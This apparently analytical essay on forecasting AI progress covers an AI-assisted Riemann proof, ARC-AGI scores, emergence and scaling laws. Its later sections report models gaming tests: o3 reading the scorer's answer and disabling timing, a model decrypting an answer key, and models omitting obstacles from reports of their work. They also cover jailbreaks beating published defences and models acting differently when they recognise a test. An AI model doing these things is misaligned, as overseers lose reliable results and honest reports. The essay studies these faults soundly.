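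No independent body has vouched for the whole collection. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to have errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified.

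### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and if the hypothesis is true, the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong.

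In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked the company's model Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed but raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved" than the week before. On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with an internal version of Claude in about six weeks.

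He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, with a four-page note but no ordinary paper. A correct Lean file proves the claim stated at its top, so a checker must confirm both that the reasoning is valid and that the claim is the Riemann hypothesis. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics, expressed "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By early December the position was as follows.

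| Question | Who has examined it | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal claim really the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory, who had vetted the library's version; two programs that compared it with Alpöge's | Yes |
| Does every step follow? | Dozens of people who compiled the code; several independent proof-checking programs | Yes |
| Does a version cut to 76,000 lines also pass? | Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo | Yes |
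| Can a mathematician follow the whole argument? | Rubinstein, in a 265-page account; Olga Holtz of Berkeley, in a six-page note on the main idea | Not yet |
| How much of the work did Claude do? | Alpöge, in his own account | Not independently checked |

Different people wrote the proof-checking programs in different languages, and two of the programs come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false argument. Nobody has to trust Alpöge or his employer, Anthropic, on whether the proof is correct, so it matters little that Anthropic sold its shares to the public that same week.

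Human understanding is taking longer. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes that Rubinstein's account still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, has not decided whether to award the prize. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) says that "rigorous human understanding" is still to come. The prize rules also require publication in a journal, followed by two years in which mathematicians generally accept the result.

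The last row of the table matters most for forecasting. Alpöge says he chose the approach and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, in areas where he is not an expert. He also drew on other people's work. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge's timeline begins with a technique that OpenAI announced on 6 October. The proof is good evidence of what a strong mathematician and a strong model can do together, but weaker evidence of what the model could do alone.

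Few people had expected a proof so soon. Mowshowitz reports that the Metaculus forecast was about 2035 just before the announcement and had been in the 2040s as recently as July. He adds that many users do not update their forecasts often, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier. Tao reportedly said 35 days before the announcement that the problem needed something beyond current AI, "maybe 2050". But in December 2024 Matt Schwartz had bet the mathematician Daniel Litt, at even odds, that a proof would appear by the end of 2026. Schwartz won $200.

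### Are larger systems different in kind?

Steinhardt had offered a general reason for such surprises early in 2022, before the first results of his contest. In a series of essays, *More Is Different for AI*, he argued that as AI systems grow, they change in kind as well as in degree. He took the title from the physicist Philip Anderson, who wrote in 1972 that large collections of simple things often behave in ways nobody would expect from a few of them. For example, a large enough lump of uranium starts a chain reaction, while a small one is fairly harmless.

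One of his examples from AI is statistical translation, which eventually overcame many of Bar-Hillel's objections. Weaver suggested using statistics in 1949, but IBM's researchers published their first statistical model only in 1988. It learned from almost three million sentences, which few people could have afforded to store a decade earlier. Cheaper storage made a different method possible. Another example is GPT-3, which could do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had not trained it specifically to do so.

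Steinhardt concluded that forecasting from trends partly undermines itself, because one of the trends is that trends keep breaking. He dated his four main examples to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021. Four hand-picked examples cannot establish that breaks are becoming more frequent, and he admitted that selection and his better memory of recent events had probably affected the list. He still thought that well-chosen experiments on present systems could reveal a lot about later ones.

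In June 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected many more cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters, when the score rose sharply. If most important abilities arrive like this, forecasters will get no warning from smaller models' scores.

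### A reply from the scoring rule

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues answered in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the emergent abilities they examined appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. When they scored arithmetic answers by how close they were to the right string of digits, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also produced sudden "abilities" in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

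In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a model that gets each step right with probability *p* solves a *k*-step problem with probability *p*ᵏ.

| Success per step | Ten-step problem | Hundred-step problem |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | practically 0% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 97% | 74% | 5% |
| 99.7% | 97% | 74% |

In each row, the model makes between a third and a tenth as many mistakes per step as in the row before. This is steady improvement on individual steps, but someone who marked only the final answers to ten-step problems would see a failing system become a good one. The last column may also help to explain why research mathematics seemed out of reach for so long. At 97% accuracy per step, a model does well on competition problems but almost never completes a hundred-step proof. The real process is more complicated, because some steps are harder than others and a reasoning model can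 notice and correct its mistakes.

Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation makes sudden abilities less mysterious, but they still matter because mathematicians need the whole proof to be right. OpenAI lost three manuscripts because of the wrong sign in them. A forecaster in 2021 could in principle have tracked success per step instead of the score on MATH, but someone would have had to mark the individual steps of thousands of solutions, and the forecaster would then have had to guess how reliable the steps would become.

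The scoring rule doesn't explain everything either. It is irrelevant to Steinhardt's example of cheaper storage, and Minerva's jump depended on new training data and on voting among many answers. Forecasters in 2021 would have had to foresee that someone would try both within a year. The errors on MATH therefore had at least two causes. The score revealed little about progress while it was near zero, and the trend in model size didn't account for better methods.

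### A favourable case?

Progress in mathematics may overstate how fast AI is improving overall. Reinforcement learning needs measurable results, and in mathematics a computer can reward every correct answer and every valid Lean proof without human help. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes Lean's checker as literal and remorseless, which makes it hard for a model to earn rewards with a plausible but wrong argument. Few other kinds of work can be checked this way. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", which would include much of programming but exclude much of what managers and teachers do.

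The objection needs some qualification because ordinary written proofs are hard to check. In February 2026 OpenAI tried its model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems from specialists. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness there "is hard to establish without expert review", and the company initially thought one of the answers was probably right but had to retract that view. Automatic checking also does not guarantee fast progress. A computer can mark guesses about altered photographs, yet that was the one benchmark in Steinhardt's contest where forecasters overestimated progress.

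But AI may not improve as quickly at work that no program can mark. A few days after the Riemann proof, Mowshowitz wrote in his weekly newsletter that AI systems "remain remarkably bad" at writing. He quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had given several models the build-up to a scene in an obscure detective novel and asked them to write what came next. She found that they did better when asked to predict the scene than when asked to write it, but good prose was still very hard to get.

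## The ARC-AGI puzzles

Developers can train a model on as many mathematics problems as they can check. In 2019 François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, designed a test on which he hoped this kind of practice would help very little. Language models did badly on it for five years but have since mastered two versions and are well on the way to mastering a third.

### Skill and the efficiency of gaining it

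In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence. Programmers can build skill in, as Deep Blue's designers did for chess, or produce it with enough training data, and the resulting system may be useless at anything else. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his measure for one task is

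intelligence = generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience),

averaged over many tasks. Generalisation difficulty is high when the situations in the test differ greatly from those the system has practised on. Suppose two systems reach the same standard at a new board game, one after ten games and the other after ten million. Chollet would call the first far more intelligent, provided that neither started with more relevant knowledge.

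Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, so Chollet also wrote a practical test, which he now calls ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, as Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) explains. One rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. Solvers need only ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry, but the rule changes from puzzle to puzzle. In the small invented example below, the letters stand for colours (G is grey) and the dots for empty cells.

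| Example 1, before | Example 1, after | Example 2, before | Example 2, after | New grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R · G · · | R · G · R | · B G · · | · B G B · | Y Y G · · |
| R R G · · | R R G R R | · B G · · | · B G B · | Y · G · · |
| · R G · · | · R G R · | B B G · · | B B G B B | · Y G · · |

In each example, mirroring the left-hand shape onto the right produces every row correctly, whereas copying it unchanged produces only one correct row. The rows of the answer are therefore Y Y G Y Y, then Y · G · Y, then · Y G Y ·.

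A score on such puzzles still measures skill. Chollet gave each puzzle a new rule so that the score would also be evidence of efficient learning, but that evidence is weaker if a developer has trained the model on thousands of similar puzzles.

### Three versions

Chollet and Mike Knoop, a founder of the software company Zapier, launched the ARC Prize in 2024, and their foundation now runs the official tests. The table shows how people and AI systems have done.

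| Version | Date | Who or what | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2024 | People, on average (public puzzles) | 64% | — |
| 1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | — |
| 1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | — |
| 1 | December 2024 | o3, preview | 75.7% | about $200 |
| 1 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| 1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | — |
| 2 | 2025 | People, on average | about 60% | about $17 |
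| 2 | May 2025 | o3, as released | 3% | under $1 |
| 2 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| 2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | — |
| 3 | 2026 | People | every game solved by someone | about $13, plus $5 if completed |
| 3 | March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | — |
| 3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | — |
| 3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | — |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | at least $237 |
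| 3 | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | — |

The July scores come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the December score comes from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*. The cost for Astra is a minimum because ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives only the total, $26,098, which covers at most the 110 non-public games.

The second version, from March 2025, kept the grids but used rules that interact, so one part of a puzzle may determine how to treat another. Chollet had guessed in December 2024 that o3 might score below 30% on it. The o3 that OpenAI released a few months later scored 3%.

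The third version consists of 135 small games with no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, which also gives the March score in the table, explains that the score for each level a system completes is

(human actions / AI actions)²,

with a maximum of 1. A system that finished every level but needed three times as many actions as the human baseline would score only 11%. A very low score can therefore hide some success, although it can also mean complete failure.

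At launch, the human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder, while ARC Prize's September report describes it as the median of the players who completed a level. Under the launch rule, a person who took twice as many actions as the second-best player would have scored 25%. People solved every game, but an average person would not necessarily score 100%.

In July 2026, when the record was 7.8%, Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that extending the line on the chart would put saturation at the end of the year. Though crude and based on a few points, this extrapolation came much closer to the outcome than a forecast that took 7.8% as a sign of a lasting limit.

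### What moved the scores

The jump in scores on the first version came from reasoning at answer time. Larger and better language models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, had added five percentage points in four years. o3, a reasoning model like o1, could propose a rule, test it on the examples and try another if it failed, all before answering. With 172 times as much computation, it reached 87.5%. Chollet suggested that o3 was searching through possible chains of thought, much as AlphaZero searches through moves, but he was guessing, because OpenAI had not published how it worked.

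Other researchers built the search explicitly. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations such as "mirror" and "copy" and kept those that fitted the examples. In a later system called SOAR, a language model writes the candidate programs and then trains on the record of its own search. ARC Prize credits it with up to 52% on the first version. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a system with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the second version's public puzzles, at $0.000035 per puzzle. That is more than four times o3's score, though on a different set of puzzles. Faisal reports that by December 2026 four contest teams had passed 85% on the second version, on which the previous year's winner had scored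 24%.

Training aimed at such puzzles also helped. OpenAI trained the o3 preview on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. The o3 it later released, at its medium setting, scored about 53% on the first version. Cognizant trained a model with only 75 million parameters on ARC puzzles alone. It solved about 76% of the first version's public evaluation set but 17% of the second's, so much of what it learned evidently didn't carry over to the second version, even though the puzzles have the same format.

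The same doubt applies to Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved over its predecessor far less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than the older model. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributed the ARC-AGI-3 gain to better reasoning, and both explanations may be partly right.

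### Was Chollet right about language models?

Chollet's narrower claim was that making language models larger would not be enough. The scores up to GPT-4o support this, as does Cognizant's small model, which did far better on the first version of the puzzles than much larger models had. Scale may still have been necessary for general systems, since o3 and its successors started from large language models.

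Chollet's broad claim was that the whole language-model approach was a detour. In June 2024 he said that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", a remark repeated in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026). He complained that leading laboratories had stopped publishing their research and that language models were drawing attention away from other ideas. Nobody can check what would have happened otherwise, but six months later OpenAI made the breakthrough on his own test by training a language model to reason.

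Chollet welcomed o3 as a real advance in adapting to new tasks, and said that giving GPT-4 more computation could not have produced the same result. He argued that the models improved because developers added what he had said was missing. ARC Prize (2025) ranked reasoning systems with the invention of language models, but maintained that general intelligence would need further new ideas. Chollet's account is a fair reading of the narrow claim, but it is less convincing as a defence of the broad one, because developers can add what the models lack. The same objection applies to LeCun's restriction to "pure" language models.

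ARC Prize has also admitted that one of its own forecasts was wrong. Before launching the third version, it expected that AI systems might solve the games but would need many more actions than people do. With OpenAI's own memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This result is directly relevant to Chollet's definition because it concerns how much experience of a new game the system needs. But the definition also counts the experience and knowledge Astra gained in training, which the result leaves out.

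### Two scores on one day

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize gave Astra a score of 62.7% under the Standard harness and 99.9% under the Provider Adapter harness. Under the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarises the earlier conversation when it gets long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
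|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

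The dispute had begun in July, when OpenAI complained about the official result for GPT-5.6 Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action, and the score rose from 7.8% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning. That is nearly five times as high, rather than the three times in OpenAI's title, so the two figures probably don't come from the same set of games.

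ARC Prize had a good reason to be strict. In an earlier trial with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The people who built the harness had done much of the thinking. In reply to OpenAI, Chollet ruled out software made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use, if the settings and the cost are clear. OpenAI's two settings meet that condition. Other claims are harder to judge. For example, Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Opus 5 with the company's own harness.

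The 62.7% is the figure to compare with other models' scores under the Standard harness. Many reports instead compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as TNW admits its own launch coverage did. The 99.9% better indicates what a customer's system can do, and a capability belongs to a whole system, including its memory. A person who forgot everything but a page of notes after each move would also play worse. The gap between scores with and without the adapter has not closed since. Faisal reports that in December a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%.

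### Moving the goalposts

OpenAI presented Astra as the probable start of artificial general intelligence. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with that phrase. ARC Prize called the model a step change but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It is already preparing a fourth version of the puzzles for early 2027.

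Critics call this moving the goalposts. The foundation publishes a test that AI fails, people cite the failure as proof that AI lacks real intelligence, and once a model passes, the foundation publishes a harder test. The publicity for the third version gave these critics some support. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that Chollet said any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI. The best score under the Standard harness then rose more than a hundredfold in under six months.

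ARC Prize replies that each version isolates a remaining gap between AI and people, and that its definition of AGI, a system that can acquire any skill a human can as efficiently as a human can, has not changed. When it launched the third version, it also said that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. Chollet's remark to the press is consistent with this, because AI can make real progress towards AGI without reaching it. The games also have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of what people do.

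The reply is sound up to a point. A test can reveal a gap when a system fails, but a pass shows only that this particular gap has closed. The critics would still have a point if no number of passes could ever count. Chollet answered that objection in December 2024, when he said we would know AGI had arrived once it became impossible to write tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard, there has been progress. It took five years for a model to score above 75% on the first version, less than sixteen months on the second and less than nine months on the third, although developers now also know the format and can train for it.

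The fourth version may show whether ARC Prize keeps to this standard. Faisal says it will address an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas. If most ordinary people can't do those tasks easily, a low score would no longer show that AI lacks something people have, and the critics' complaint would be much stronger.

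## What older systems did foretell

GPT-3 solved none of the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2020, and six years later the best models solved nearly all of them. Its score was a poor guide to later models, but some other properties of weak systems have carried over to stronger ones. The average prediction error of large models has followed formulas that researchers fitted to small ones. Two faults that researchers described between 2013 and 2016 also still affect today's far more capable models.

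### A formula for prediction error

Researchers measure a language model's error with its loss, also called log-perplexity. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows. Each doubling of the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%, provided the model had enough data and computation. The trends spanned more than six orders of magnitude, though Kaplan and colleagues noted that they must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

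Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. The second term is the added loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the added loss from its limited training data. *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are fitted constants.

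Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) showed in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the original fitting procedure stopped too early. They reconstructed much of the data from a published chart and obtained *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *α* = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and *β* = 0.3658. The table applies these constants to two DeepMind models that used about the same training compute.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
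| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Penalty for size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Penalty for training | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss (L) | 2.000 | 1.974 |

Before training Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues predicted from models of at most about 16 billion parameters that it would be slightly better than Gopher, although it is a quarter of the size. Chinchilla did prove better, scoring 67.5% on MMLU, over seven points more than Gopher.

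Kaplan and colleagues would have advised against this design. For ten times as much compute, they recommended 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as many training tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow in equal proportion. Loss still declined smoothly in the larger experiments, even though they overturned the earlier advice about how to balance model size and training data.

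The formula also becomes less accurate the further it is extrapolated. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, fitted it to the lower-compute runs in Hoffmann's data and tried to predict runs with 50 times as much compute. The predictions were noticeably worse than the fit to known data, and they deteriorated further as the gap in compute widened. How much improvement remains is also uncertain, because the estimate of *E* depends on the fit. Unlimited model size and data would lower Chinchilla's loss by 0.16 under the corrected constants and by 0.23 under the original, unrounded ones.

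### The forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI used a scaling law to forecast a model that it was still training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company fitted

L = aC^b + c

to smaller models, where *C* is training compute and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. None of these models had used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and reports that it predicted the final loss accurately.

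OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from a benchmark called HumanEval, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It averaged the logarithm of the success rate, so that going from one success in 1,000 attempts to one in 100 counted as much as going from one in ten to certainty. This measure shows progress at very low success rates, where an ordinary score barely changes. But the method works only if the smaller models occasionally succeed, and OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. It sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were close for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest.

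Extrapolation would have failed on another task, Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by the odds at the time and ignore how it turned out. Among earlier models, the larger ones had done worse, but GPT-4 reversed that trend.

### OpenAI's figures since GPT-3.5

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's base models, meaning models before reinforcement learning and other later training. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that the test data are a fixed snapshot of company code that the models did not train on. The table gives the main values from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, with each loss L converted into the geometric average probability for the correct token (e^−L).

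| Base model | Loss | Typical probability | Abilities that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive reasoning in written steps |
| Model behind the recent mathematics results | about 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

These losses are not comparable with those of Gopher and Chinchilla, which come from different text.

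The loss has kept falling, but not at a steady rate. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In that time, OpenAI's systems went from struggling with ARC-AGI to winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. Most of that progress came from training models to reason. Pachocki acknowledges that this training does not reduce the loss, so someone who followed only the loss would have missed the progress it produced.

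The loss then fell steeply in 2026. Pachocki attributes this mostly to earlier investments in research and computing. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studies AI trends, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that, but notes that the test set is small and that a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens may have affected the comparison.

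### Why the loss does not tell us which abilities will appear

Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.7, but says he doesn't know what they will be. It also wasn't clear beforehand what models would be able to do at 0.91 or 0.76. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, published by If Anyone Builds It to accompany a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the same point about chess. The line for perplexity is easy to extend, but nobody can work out from it how well a future model will play.

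The loss is still informative about abilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) summarises evidence that models with the same loss have the same capabilities if they trained on the same data, even when they differ in size and architecture. But researchers can find out what those capabilities are only by testing a model at that loss, which they can't do until someone has built one. Comparisons are also harder when the training data may differ. Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's own test set, close to that of the GPT-5.6 Sol base model, but the two may have different strengths if they trained on different data.

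Performance on individual tasks often changes erratically as the loss falls. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. On the others, performance jumped suddenly, fell, rose and then fell, fluctuated widely or showed no trend. Small differences in the experiment also affected the pattern. On one test of common sense, performance rose and then fell in one study but improved smoothly in another that gave more answer choices.

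*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes much of the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probabilities that models give the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 30%. It gets the question right if the three wrong answers have probabilities of 25%, 10% and 5%, but wrong if one of them has 35%. The loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the probability of the correct answer, while the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong ones.

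### Gaming the measure

In December 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an AI agent that had learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers trained the agent with reinforcement learning to score as many points as possible. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and never finished the race, yet the agent scored about 20% more than human players on average.

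Six months earlier, Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues had warned about this problem, which they called reward hacking, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They imagined a cleaning robot that is rewarded whenever it sees no mess, and so could earn the reward by switching off its camera. They expected the problem to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex.

Language models now do similar things. In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had tried to cheat in 39 of 128 runs on one set of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set. In the first set, the model could usually see the scoring code. When METR asked it to write a faster program, for example, o3 searched the computer's memory for the answer the scoring software had already calculated, then disabled part of the timing. METR asked o3 ten times whether this was what the user wanted,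 and it answered no every time. The old fault has therefore survived in a system that can recognise it, unlike the boat agent, which had no concept of what its designers wanted.

In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini measured cheating more directly. They changed the automatic tests for programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. A model could then pass only by ignoring the instructions. On one version, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time.

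Anthropic described a stranger case in March 2026. On two of the 1,266 problems in a web-search benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that it was taking a test, worked out which one, and found and decrypted the answer key. Nobody had told it not to, so this is a milder form of cheating than o3's. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* gives his impression that Astra aims for whatever an AI grader will rate highly. The rates come from different tests, so they can't show whether cheating is becoming more common, but it has persisted through several generations of models, and METR has to allow for it when measuring time horizons.

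### Small changes that cause errors

Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the second persistent fault in 2013, in image classifiers. They took pictures that a network had classified correctly and searched for the smallest changes that would make the network misclassify them. They succeeded with every network they tried, and the altered pictures looked the same as the originals to a person. Networks with a different design or different training data also misclassified many of these pictures.

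Ian Goodfellow and colleagues explained a year later how invisible changes can have a large effect. Imagine a perceptron that adds up 150,528 inputs, the number of colour values in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with weights of about 0.01 in size. Someone who knows the weights can change each value by 0.007, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction raises the total. The total then rises by

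150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007 ≈ 10.5.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically shift the sum by only about 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that larger networks behave enough like such a sum to share the weakness.

Progress on this problem has been slow. On the altered photographs in Steinhardt's forecasting contest, the best accuracy in June 2022 was 66.6%. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record to about 74% in 2024, when networks could classify the unaltered versions almost perfectly. Superhuman systems can have similar weaknesses. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, which plays Go better than any person. Their program won more than 97% of its games by getting KataGo to blunder, although it played Go poorly itself.

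With language models, the attacker changes words instead of pixels. Meghana Rajeev and colleagues found in 2025 that adding an irrelevant remark about how much cats sleep could more than double a reasoning model's chance of getting a mathematics problem wrong. Later that year, Milad Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and similar attacks. Their attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the inventors of most had reported that attackers almost never succeeded. OpenAI wrote in its report on GPT-6.2, which Mowshowitz quotes, that it had to adjust the models after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse.

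These failures don't all have the same cause. A jailbreak that works by telling a persuasive story is more like fooling a person than altering pixels. But in older and newer systems alike, someone who can try many inputs will usually find one that makes the system fail.

### Recognising a test

Some behaviour of current models has no clear forerunner in older ones. An image classifier from 2013 could not behave differently in a test, because it could not represent the idea of a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use, and asked models to tell them apart. They measured how often a model rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, where guessing would give 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 83%, compared with 92% for people.

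Models also raise the possibility that they are being tested without being asked. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had done so in about 13% of the conversations that Anthropic's automatic auditing system generated. Such counts miss cases where a model recognizes a test but doesn't mention it. OpenAI has since reported more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and Pachocki expects a further increase as the loss falls.

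If a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, its test results are a weaker guide to how it behaves in ordinary use, and an even weaker guide to how its successors will behave. Anthropic found some evidence of this in Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved somewhat more often when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test.

### Known methods or new ones?

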